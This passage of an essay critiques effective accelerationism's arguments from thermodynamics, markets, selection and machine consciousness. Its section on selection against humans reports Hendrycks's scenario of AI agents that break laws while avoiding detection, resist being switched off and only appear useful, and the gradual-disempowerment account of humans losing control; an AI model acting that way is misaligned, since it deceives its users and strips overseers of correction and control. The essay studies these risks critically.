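The comparison between futures comes from *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), a later paper by England's group that the *Notes* cites. The paper considers matter that an outside force keeps pushing, as sunlight pushes the chemistry of a pond. A burst of energy can carry particles over a barrier and into a new arrangement. If the energy then leaks away as heat, it can't carry them back. After many such bursts, the matter may end up in arrangements it reached by absorbing and shedding unusually large amounts of energy, and it will look well adapted to the outside force. England calls this dissipative adaptation.

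The paper compares the probabilities p of two outcomes, II and III, that start from the same situation and have the same time to develop. With some simplifying assumptions,

ln[p(II) / p(III)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln r + ΔΨ − ΔΦ.

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome, and r is the probability of the reverse journey to the start. Ψ is the average heat dissipated in reaching the outcome, in units of k_B T, and Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies. Only Ψ supports e/acc's premise, in that the outcome reached with more dissipation is more likely if everything else is equal.

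Other things are seldom equal. Suppose that II dissipates 10 units more heat than III, which alone would make II 22,000 times as likely. If the journey back from II is also e¹² times less likely than the journey back from III, II is about seven times less likely than III overall. Cases like this arise naturally because, by Crooks's theorem, heavy dissipation means that a journey is much more probable than its reverse. That can be true because the journey out is easy or merely because the journey back is nearly impossible.

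Perunov and colleagues gave "two significant reasons to doubt" that their formula would be useful. Finding the reversal probabilities requires knowing the rate of every possible transition, and anyone who knew those rates could instead simulate the system and "just see what happens". The averages in the exact version also depend heavily on events too rare to measure. Perunov and colleagues eased the second problem by counting only the likely paths. They then argued for a general tendency towards states that form through reliable absorption and dissipation of energy, and illustrated it with simple models.

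England was even more cautious in 2015. He wrote that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true", in a passage that a mathematics student quotes in the comments on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post about e/acc's physics. A history of absorbing energy doesn't guarantee that a system can go on absorbing it. Sometimes the most likely result is "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", so dissipation does not necessarily increase over time. He added that, close to equilibrium, his idea is consistent with an older result by Ilya Prigogine, in which a system settles where it produces entropy at the *lowest* possible rate.

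Some physicists defend a principle of maximum entropy production, which is closer to what the founders need. It is a separate hypothesis from England's, and *Steady State of a Dissipative Flow-Controlled System* (2009) cites critics who suspect that one derivation of the principle works only near equilibrium.

Small-scale tests of dissipative adaptation have been encouraging. Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) reported that the first tests, which were computer simulations, appeared to show how order can arise from nothing. A Wired article summarised by MIT News said that the simulations seemed to back England's general thesis, "though the implications for real life remain speculative". *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) found the effect in a simple quantum model, where the most organised state was the one that had absorbed the most work and then released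 the most heat. *Emergence of energy-avoiding and energy-seeking behaviours in nonequilibrium dissipative quantum systems* (2022) described both kinds of behaviour, which fits England's warning that seeking energy is only one possibility. These results make dissipative adaptation a respectable hypothesis about driven matter, but they are far from being evidence about civilisations.

### From molecules to civilisations

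*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* finds no error in England's mathematics but doubts that it can support such large conclusions. England's theory applies to a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while something outside does work on it, as the Sun does on the Earth. As far as anyone knows, there is nothing outside the universe to do work on it, so the theory could not describe a "will of the universe".

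The theory predicts little even about planets. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same total amount of sunlight, yet it is lifeless. Scientists still have to study a planet's chemistry in detail to find out whether it will produce life. The post makes the same point with the example of a tree. Sunlight that misses the leaves warms the soil and turns into heat anyway, so the tree barely changes how much entropy the plot of land produces.

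Commenters on the post disputed this example. The mathematics student thought that a tree dissipates more than bare ground, and the author conceded that it might depend on details such as the colour of the soil. Another commenter suggested looking at a patch of air a hundred metres up, where most sunlight passes through unused and a structure that caught the light would dissipate far more than empty air. This is a fair defence of England's idea as an account of how some structures could arise. It doesn't help the founders much, because if the answer depends on where one draws the boundary, the theory no longer favours one future for everything.

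At the largest scales, the entropy argument has the unwelcome implication that feeding black holes is better than sustaining life. Black holes hold far more entropy than all the stars and living things together. By the post's calculation, dropping a supply of nutrients into a black hole left by a dead star always produces more entropy than feeding it to bacteria. The post also describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses the entire output of the Milky Way and steers two small black holes apart to save an inhabited system. Preventing that one merger would cancel trillions of years of the civilisation's own entropy production, so if its goal were to produce entropy, it should have let the black holes collide.

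The founders could reply that they care about energy put to good use. The *Notes* does shift from converting free energy "to more entropy" in its early lines to civilisations converting it "to utility" in the line about the will of the universe. But physics has no quantity called utility. A forest fire and a hospital both turn free energy into heat, and preferring the hospital requires a judgement about what is useful.

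The claim that intelligence dissipates more than other things is also shaky. A kettle uses about a hundred times as much power as a human brain. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and would turn it into heat even without people. Several centuries of technology have raised that total by less than 0.02 per cent. A much larger civilisation could do more, and intelligence is good at finding fuel that would otherwise stay locked up, such as uranium. But efficient machines like those Extropic hopes to build will raise total dissipation only if people or machines respond by running many more of them, and whether they do depends on economics.

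Thermodynamics is an especially odd foundation for a movement about speed. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, diamond has more free energy than graphite, so thermodynamics favours its turning into graphite, but the change is so slow that diamond rings last for generations. The speed of a reaction depends on the barriers in its way, which chemists study separately, as kinetics. Similarly, England's bound restricts only the ratio of g to δ. If one replicator copies itself and decays ten times as fast as another, it grows ten times as fast with the same minimum entropy production per copy. The formula for dissipative adaptation does take account of time, but only through transition rates that someone has to supply, so it doesn't give engineers a reason to hurry either.

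### From what happens to what should happen

Even if all these objections failed, and physics did favour more and more intelligence on any substrate, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help bring that about. David Hume noticed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality tend to move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. A conclusion about what people ought to do needs at least one premise about what is good or required, and the first four steps of the thermodynamic argument contain none.

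The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, made a similar objection in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". Some of his contemporaries wanted to derive morality from the struggle for existence, and he answered that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." The objection also applies to e/acc's argument from physics. A government that bans large AI models obeys the laws of thermodynamics as strictly as the engineers who build them, so those laws can't show that either is acting more in accordance with nature.

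Huxley also warned that people confuse "fittest" with "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic organisms. He thought a society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" rather than by imitating it. That advice doesn't follow from biology either. It comes from Huxley's own moral views, and e/acc's founders need moral views of their own to recommend the opposite.

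The founders might try to close the gap by defining "good" as whatever promotes the growth of intelligence, or whatever the universe favours. The philosopher G. E. Moore called this the naturalistic fallacy in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He tested such definitions by asking whether they leave a question open. Someone can be certain that a future contains more captured energy and still sensibly wonder whether it is a good future. If the two phrases meant the same thing, that would be like wondering whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore's test has a known weakness, since people could once sensibly wonder whether water was H₂O, and it is. So the test doesn't rule out that goodness might turn out to *be* some physical quantity. But the founders offer no evidence for this comparable to the evidence chemists had that water is H₂O.

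A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the objection in a comment. Suppose your mother has cancer, and her doctor says that he could treat her but that it would be wrong to, because it is the "will of the universe" that she die so that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body can nourish younger living things. He spends the rest of the appointment explaining nitrogen mineralisation. His science may all be correct, but it gives her no reason to refuse treatment.

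A supporter of e/acc can fairly object that the doctor has misunderstood the theory. The goal of e/acc is to expand life and intelligence, and a living woman contributes more to that than a dead one. This objection reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. It implies that the doctor should treat her because of what she adds to civilisation's growth, so the answer might change if she were old and frail and the treatment expensive. Most people think he should treat her because she wants to live and her life matters. Anyone who thinks the same about humanity won't be satisfied with a reason for protecting people that applies only while they are useful to that growth.

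There is also a problem with Verdon's claim that nobody can stop progress. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks that a person thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity, and a bias as irresistible as gravity would need no accelerationists. If people can resist the bias, its existence doesn't tell them whether they should. People have already resisted many natural tendencies, including the death of a large share of infants.

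One reply to Hume is that values undergo selection too. Cultures that value growth will spread, cultures that don't will shrink, and the surviving morality will be the one that physics favours. This might be right as a prediction, but it explains only which values will be common. If a slaveholding empire conquered all its neighbours, its values would become common too, but its victims would not have been wrong to oppose slavery. The argument could also be used to defend the wish that humanity should survive, since that wish is itself a product of selection and is very widespread.

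### The value of intelligence as a separate premise

The best reply for e/acc's supporters is to stop deriving values from physics. They could say that thermodynamics describes what can survive, and that they value intelligence for its own sake. Verdon is already close to this position, since he calls a civilisation's intelligence "the ultimate good". Hume's and Moore's objections don't apply to an argument that states its moral premise openly, and such an argument also avoids the doctor's mistake.

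This version of the argument is much stronger and relies much less on physics. Everything alive needs a supply of free energy, and a civilisation that stopped finding any would eventually die. That is a good reason to build power stations and perhaps to settle other planets. But it is an equally good reason for someone who wants biological humans to last for a billion years, so it doesn't favour Verdon's view over theirs.

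Physics also can't support the founders' indifference to substrate. The equations of thermodynamics have no term for living tissue, but they have none for intelligence or pain either. If the lack of a term showed that tissue doesn't matter, it would also show that intelligence doesn't matter. The founders therefore need other grounds for claiming that minds matter and that what they run on doesn't. They would also have to put those values first wherever thermodynamics favours a different outcome. It might turn out to favour a mindless machine that converts everything in reach into copies of itself, and someone who valued intelligence would then have to oppose the "will of the universe".

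Physics could still matter to e/acc as a source of practical advice. "If you want your civilisation to last, keep growing" is a legitimate kind of "ought", because the value comes from the listener's own wish to survive. It would appeal even to people who care only about humans. But the advice is sound only if civilisations that hold back lose out to those that don't. That depends on how companies and states compete, which the Crooks theorem does not describe.

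## The argument from markets and technological competition

E/acc's founders believe that companies and states which hold back from a powerful technology will lose to those that don't. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls companies and states "meta-organisms", because each is made up of many agents that together act as a whole. Meta-organisms compete for resources, and under capitalism the resources tend to go to those that are useful to the wider civilisation, without anyone planning it. For example, if the wheat harvest fails, the price of flour rises, bakers use less of it and farmers elsewhere plant more wheat, though few of them know what happened to the harvest. The founders conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence that finds and uses energy and other useful things.

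The founders of e/acc think central control is bound to fail because regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system, information degrades as it moves up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top harms every level below. They believe even a government that watched everyone would fail, since its officials could act only on models simple enough for humans to understand. They also argue that controllers tend to suppress variety to make their job easier, and that a system without variety adapts slowly. They therefore want to leave new technologies to the market, and they describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process".

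Much of this is sound as a criticism of planning a whole economy, but it is weaker against limited rules. A government can set a speed limit without knowing where every driver is going. And if the founders are right that people can't predict a chaotic system, they also can't predict that humans will survive in it.

A market can be very good at finding and using resources while failing the people who live near them, because prices reflect what people want only if they can pay. Ireland went on exporting food during the famine of the 1840s because buyers abroad had money and the starving did not.

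### Fisher's theorem

The founders base their preference for variety on the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. According to the *Notes*, average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here means how fast a type multiplies, and variance measures how widely those rates differ between types.

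This is a common reading of the theorem, but it holds only in special cases, as Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, explains. Let pᵢ be the share of the population belonging to type i, fᵢ that type's growth rate, and f̄ the average growth rate. Then

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ pᵢ (dfᵢ/dt).

The variance term is the effect of selection, as faster-growing types take a larger share. The sum is the effect of changes in the growth rates themselves, such as when the climate shifts or a new competitor arrives. Fisher's theorem, as later biologists interpreted it, covers only the variance term. Average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance if every type's growth rate stays constant, but it can fall if the rates change.

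Suppose that AI companies are either careful or reckless about safety, and that accidents make customers distrust the whole industry. A careful company grows by 20 per cent a year if all its rivals are careful, but its growth falls as the share of reckless rivals rises, reaching zero if they are all reckless. A reckless company always grows ten percentage points faster than a careful one because it saves money on testing. Reckless companies will therefore take over the industry, and average growth will fall from 20 per cent a year to 10, even though selection favoured the faster-growing type throughout.

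The formula changes slightly when generations are separate and fitness means the factor by which a type multiplies in one generation. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) shows that, with constant fitnesses, average fitness then rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For two equally common types with fitness 1.0 and 1.2, the average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01, so average fitness rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, to 1.109. A direct count gives the same answer, since the fitter type's share grows from 50 to 54.5 per cent, which raises the average to 1.109.

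If the first type is human-run firms and the second is AI-run firms, and there are 100 of each at the start, then after 25 rounds there are still 100 human-run firms but about 9,540 AI-run ones. The human-run share has fallen to about 1 per cent, and average fitness has risen to 1.198. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, since nobody knows the real growth rates and real firms change their methods. The calculation would be the same whatever the two types were, because under Fisher's theorem the type that reproduces faster gains share, and human welfare is not a variable.

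The example also poses a problem for people who value variance, because the variance falls from 0.01 to about 0.0004 by round 25. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) states that, with constant fitnesses, selection "comes to an end when the fittest type takes over". Competition uses up the variety that the founders want to preserve, so something else has to replace it. They would answer that inventors and new firms do this if governments leave them free to experiment. That is often true, but governments also preserve variety, for example by breaking up monopolies.

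### Andreessen's machine that serves people

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, takes the term "techno-capital machine" from Land and gives it a friendlier meaning. He writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is", because it "works for us". Unlike Verdon, he treats people as the purpose of technological growth. He argues that willing buyers and sellers trade only when both gain, and that falling prices amount to a pay rise for everyone who buys the product. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates, while the rest goes to society. He also wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more, spread over several planets.

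A good deal of historical evidence supports Andreessen. Since the eighteenth century, machines have made most people far richer, and predictions of mass unemployment have repeatedly been wrong. But throughout that time, people had to run the machines, and people bought nearly everything the machines made. The record therefore can't show what would happen if machines could run without people and people were no longer the main buyers.

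Andreessen's answer is comparative advantage, a principle from the economist David Ricardo. A lawyer may type faster than her secretary and still gain by hiring him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on better-paid legal work. Similarly, people might still do some tasks even if an AI were better than them at everything. Andreessen concludes that a free market "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

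That would be a guarantee about jobs, and wages are another matter. The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. In the simplest version, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing power, A is the output from each unit of it, and H is all human work, measured by the computing power needed to replace it. A worker's wage can't exceed the cost of that computing. If three dollars' worth of computing can do a day's bookkeeping, no employer will pay a bookkeeper four.

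Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). H is limited by the number of people while Q keeps growing, so the share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that civilisation's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion people would then earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income. That limit is remote, since by the same estimates all the world's computers together now perform about 10²¹ operations a second, as many as between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains.

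Ricardo's principle doesn't prevent this result, because growth depends on some essential work, such as producing energy and food. If AIs left any of it entirely to people, the fixed number of people would hold back the whole economy. So machines eventually take on all the essential work, and people either work alongside them or do things the economy could grow without, such as crafts or hospitality. In Restrepo's model, average wages stop keeping pace with growth but still end up higher than before AGI.

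Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, is less reassuring about comparative advantage in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. A lawyer hires a secretary because she can't do both jobs at once. If an AI can start another copy of itself, its time costs only as much as running the copy. Kulveit writes that comparative advantage is consistent with wages at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At such wages, even a small inconvenience, such as people's slowness, could make them not worth hiring.

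He and Restrepo disagree less than it seems. Restrepo measures wages against prices across the whole economy, but people need particular things, such as food and housing. A wage that buys plenty of software may buy little food if demand from data centres has raised the price of land and energy.

Andreessen also argues that jobs can keep growing because human wants are infinite. But a want affects a market only when someone can pay to satisfy it, and AIs that owned property and had goals of their own could become customers too. Once the economy no longer needs human labour, the machine will serve people only if they own it, tax it or otherwise control it. Andreessen sees no conflict between markets and a welfare system for the vulnerable, but he rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

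### Selection against humans

Verdon compared AIs to dogs, which people bred to be useful, in response to Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Hendrycks writes that natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

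Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AIs, meaning systems whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose that one company tells its AI agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the first can, plus some profitable illegal things, so on average it will earn more and other companies will copy it. An AI that is troublesome to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to. Companies will check their agents' decisions at first, but after months without a serious mistake they will stop, because checking costs money and their competitors have stopped too.

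Verdon's reply describes today's market fairly well, and one of Hendrycks's examples supports it. Internet Explorer lost to Chrome because users found it slow and insecure, so selection served the users. But they could see that web pages weren't loading. As Hendrycks points out, an AI that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful, and customers who know much less than the AI may not be able to tell the difference. If AIs come to design other AIs and choose which ones to buy, humans will also have given up the control that dog breeders had over which dogs bred.

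Hendrycks grants that humans might at first add useful variety to groups of AIs, but he thinks they would later contribute about as much as toddlers on a jury.

Hendrycks's argument is weaker on how strong the selection will be. Selection favours an AI agent that breaks the law only while the profits from doing so exceed the fines, and a government can raise the fines. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart natural selection, and he proposes regulation and careful design to do this. His argument is therefore a warning about the unrestrained competition that e/acc recommends.

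He also argues that people who care mainly about filling the universe with intelligence have reason to slow AI down. Doing so would at worst lose them a few galaxies a year that they might otherwise have colonised, whereas a hasty mistake could lose them everything. The founders could answer that a civilisation that gets used to slowing down may never leave Earth, but they would need to show that this is likely enough to outweigh the risk of a mistake.

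### Gradual disempowerment

Hendrycks's selfish AIs are dangerous partly because of how they behave, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its future even if every AI followed its instructions and none tried to seize power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well mainly because they can't function without them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending amounts to about 70 per cent of GDP, so companies have to attract human workers and please human customers to make money. If AI removes the need for people, it also removes much of the reason for treating them well.

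A company that requires human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't. An AI worker can be copied in moments, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff but have few such obligations for software. When people think machines will soon do a job, they stop training for it, and employers then need the machines sooner.

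Governments depend on people too, for taxes, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI companies with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These states need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire.

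Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, because only living people could pass it on. If AIs write, recommend and discuss most of what people read, ideas that are bad for humans can spread without that limit.

The milder possible outcome is relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even grow richer while machines control an ever larger share of the economy. The 100 human-run firms in the example above were in this position, since none of them closed. The more severe possibility is absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford what they need because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. If the example had been limited to 200 firms in total, about two human-run firms would have remained after 25 rounds.

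Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a government shared out the wealth, citizens would become dependent on the state just when the state no longer depended on them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process.

### Owners, taxpayers and voters

Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that losing wages isn't the same as losing income, because people own the companies and data centres. If AIs earn nothing, all the income from their work goes to the human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition among them will push those wages down towards the cost of running an AI, because AIs are easy to copy, and governments can tax whatever is left. He also sees no reason why competition should lead to AIs owning property, since an owner can let AIs manage a fortune without supervision and still keep the proceeds.

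Davidson expects power to become highly concentrated among the few people who own capital or run governments and AI companies. He doubts that those few would lose power too, because well-aligned AIs could warn them in time and a small group could coordinate more easily. He guesses that everyone losing power even with alignment solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AIs could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

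This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose out, but it is little reassurance for people who own nothing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares, on a scale where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. In an economy that paid owners instead of workers, the distribution of income would move towards that of share ownership.

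Growiec and colleagues expect most income to eventually go to the owners of computers and robots, because these take longer to multiply than software does. They conclude that only policies aimed at this hardware would reduce inequality for long. A government could give every citizen a share of the capital, or tax the capital and pay everyone a basic income that rises with it. They assume the AI is aligned with humans, but note that income taken by an AI acting for itself would have the same effect on inequality within a country as income going to foreign owners, since the country's people would receive neither.

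Existing owners might not keep their position either. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that landowners held most of the wealth before the industrial revolution, but industrialists who started with much less soon overtook them. Davidson would answer that AI advisers can move people's money into whatever becomes valuable, but this relies on courts and governments continuing to enforce the owners' claims. As Kulveit observes in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a property right is often a row in a database that the state or a company runs.

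The remaining defence is political. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for corporations built around AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. It adds that taxes may discourage work less among AIs than among people, because AIs may have no clear sense of leisure. Humans do have these powers under current law, but Kulveit and colleagues asked why governments would keep respecting votes once they no longer needed the voters. The comparison with oil states gives some hope. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. It would be prudent to build such institutions before people lose their bargaining power.

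Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes the broader criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out how people would resist. Societies notice what is happening to them, form movements, pass laws and sometimes reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. But Jedlička is right that they don't show resistance would fail, so their scenario should be treated as a serious possibility. His criticism applies more strongly to Verdon, who told Hsu that people don't have the power to stop progress.

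### Technologies that people have restrained

The claim that nobody can stop the process rests on a real problem. If one company or country gives up a useful technology alone, its rivals gain an advantage, so each has a reason to continue even if all would be safer if they stopped. But if competitors can agree on limits and check that the others are keeping to them, each can hold back without falling behind.

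People have restrained technologies before, with mixed results. Under a treaty signed in 1987, governments have phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those chemicals were profitable, but manufacturers could develop substitutes. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. However, there was little demand for it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make such weapons.

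Nuclear power, an example Andreessen himself uses, is a closer parallel to AI. It promised great wealth and had obvious military connections, and in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000. The country had about a hundred by then. Andreessen blames "bad ideas that effectively outlawed fission" and fears that the same ideas will be used against fusion. High costs and cheap fossil fuels also played a part, and France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors. Even so, a rich country competing with the Soviet Union built far less of a powerful technology than it could have. Andreessen thinks this was a terrible mistake, but he can't consistently say that such restraint is impossible.

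AI would be harder to restrain than any of these. It has more uses and larger benefits, and a stolen model, unlike a reactor, can be copied. But training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and governments could count and control those chips. A permanent worldwide halt therefore looks unlikely, but there is still plenty of room for delays, safety rules and decisions about who owns the machines, which may be enough for humanity to survive.

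Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička also describes how believing something can make it true. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The belief that nobody can slow AI down could work the same way, since engineers and politicians who hold it have no reason to try.

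## Whether machine successors would be conscious or worth having

How bad it would be to let machines inherit the world depends on what the machines are like. E/acc's founders say they have no particular allegiance to the biological substrate, but they care about "the light of consciousness/intelligence". By their own standard, then, replacing humans is harmless only if that light survives.

Consciousness here means felt experience, which a person tasting coffee has and a coffee machine presumably doesn't. Substrate independence, the thesis that a mind could run on silicon, doesn't guarantee that machine successors would be conscious, because it leaves open whether any particular machine has a mind. Someone who copied a brain neuron by neuron would have some reason to expect the copy to feel what the original felt. That reason doesn't apply to an AI trained from scratch, because it isn't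 a copy of anyone.

### The "zombie" claim

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold, in "a simple phase transition" that more scale and optimisation can bring about. For a phase transition such as water freezing, physicists know the temperature at which it happens and can check whether it has. But the founders don't say what the threshold for consciousness is or how to tell when a machine has crossed it.

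The founders also tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because these will be at a disadvantage against "conscious/higher-level forms of intelligence". By joining "conscious" and "higher-level" with a slash, they assume part of what they need to show. It is close to a truism that smarter systems beat less smart ones, but they need an argument that a conscious system would beat an equally smart one that feels nothing.

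Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. It would behave exactly as the person does and use as much energy, so it could never be at a disadvantage. The founders must mean a machine that works differently from a brain and matches a conscious being's abilities without feeling anything. For such machines to lose out, consciousness must be useful, it must be the most efficient way to get that benefit, and competition among machines must produce it.

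The best evidence that consciousness is useful is that people have it, since evolution tends to remove features that use a lot of energy and do nothing, such as the eyes of cave fish. But evolution also keeps harmless by-products, such as the red colour of blood, which comes from haemoglobin and has no function. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have blindsight: they insist that they see nothing, yet can point to objects in front of them. They seldom use this ability until an experimenter asks them to guess, so awareness may help people act on what they perceive.

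Even if consciousness helps people, it may be an inefficient way for a machine to do the same job. Engineers don't have to work with slow, noisy neurons as evolution did, so their machines may not need consciousness, just as aeroplanes don't need to flap their wings. *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism* recounts that the novelist George Eliot explored this idea in 1879, through a character who speculates that machines able to reproduce themselves would gain power by leaving behind the "futile cargo" of consciousness.

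Competition could therefore favour either conscious or unconscious machines. Suppose two kinds of machine start in equal numbers and differ only in that one is conscious. If the unconscious kind multiplies 1 per cent faster in each round of copying because it uses slightly less energy, it will outnumber the conscious kind by about 21,000 to one after 1,000 rounds. If consciousness gives a 1 per cent advantage instead, the ratio will be reversed. The founders' conclusion depends on which kind has the advantage, and they offer no evidence about that.

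Competition can also fail to produce a better design. Vertebrates have had a blind spot in each eye for some 500 million years because no series of small improvements leads from their eye to one like the octopus's, which has none. And customers pay for what an AI does but can't see whether it feels anything, so they can't reward it for feeling.

AI models already write software and prove theorems. If they are unconscious, fairly intelligent zombies already exist and are commercially successful. The founders could reply that today's models are below the threshold, but they don't say where it is, so they could say the same about any future model, however capable.

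In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a society far more advanced than ours that contains no conscious beings, full of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit". He called it "a Disneyland with no children" and presented it as an extreme case rather than a forecast. In an essay on Slate Star Codex Abridged, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that ruthless competition might eliminate love, family, art and hobbies because they don't directly maximize productivity. He understands Bostrom to be worried that consciousness could be eliminated too.

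Even if machine successors were conscious, their lives might not be good. Pain helps animals avoid damage, and competition could favour machines that suffer if suffering made them work harder. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that mass-produced digital minds could derive vast benefits from relatively few resources. If that is right, they could presumably also suffer on a vast scale with similarly few resources. The founders of effective accelerationism want to spread consciousness, but their argument gives no reason to think that the new minds would be glad to be alive.

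### The evidence on machine consciousness

The founders' hopes fit best with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, whatever it is made of. If functionalists are right, a machine with the right organisation would be conscious. Working from this idea, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories in 2023 and looked for them in AI systems. One indicator is a "workspace" that broadcasts information to many specialised parts at once. Their analysis suggested that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that no obvious technical barriers prevented building one with the indicators. They published a refined version of the method in 2025.

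AI has changed so much since 2023 that the original verdict is little guide to current models. But the method is still awkward for the founders of effective accelerationism, because it doesn't count size as evidence of consciousness, and a huge model with the wrong organisation would fail.

In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) propose metrics for adaptive self-maintenance, emergent complexity and a system's rudimentary ability to model itself. They leave open whether AI could be conscious "in a functional sense". A high score would be evidence that a machine keeps itself going and tracks its own states, but it couldn't settle whether the machine feels anything, because functionalists and their opponents disagree about whether such abilities are enough.

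Asking language models whether they are conscious doesn't help much, since they learn from text in which people describe their feelings. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to check some of what they report. He recorded the pattern of activity that accompanied a concept in a Claude model, later inserted that pattern, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and false alarms were rare. This is decent evidence that some models have limited access to their own internal states, but weak evidence that they feel anything, since a system can report on its own state without feeling, as a car's dashboard does.

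The theories behind the checklists are in dispute. In 2025 a large group of laboratories published a test of two leading ones, global workspace theory and integrated information theory, on 256 people. The results contradicted some predictions of each. The two theories have very different implications for AI. According to global workspace theory, an ordinary computer could be conscious if it ran the right kind of program. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and a conventional digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs.

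In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation is not enough for consciousness, which depends on "our nature as living organisms". A program can run on many different computers, but a brain has no clean division between software and hardware, because what a neuron does depends partly on how it feeds and repairs itself. Seth also thinks that feelings originate in the brain's work of keeping the body alive, and a data centre has no comparable task.

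Functionalists often answer with the case of gradual uploading, in which artificial parts slowly replace a woman's neurons. She goes on behaving normally, so it seems odd to suppose that her experience fades away unnoticed. Seth can reply that neurons do so many things that no part could do the same job unless it was more or less alive. That is a fair objection to the thought experiment, though it doesn't show that metabolism matters for consciousness. Every being known to be conscious is alive, but all of them also evolved on Earth, so it is hard to say which of their shared features are essential.

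Seth considers conscious machines unlikely along current trajectories but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) also argues that hardware matters. According to this paper, a system is a genuine agent in the relevant sense only if its physical processes directly implement its thinking, so that its software "lives or dies with the hardware". Some unconventional chips might come closer to meeting this condition than ordinary processors do. Extropic's chips use random electrical noise in their computations, so Verdon's own hardware may be a slightly better candidate than the digital machines behind current AI.

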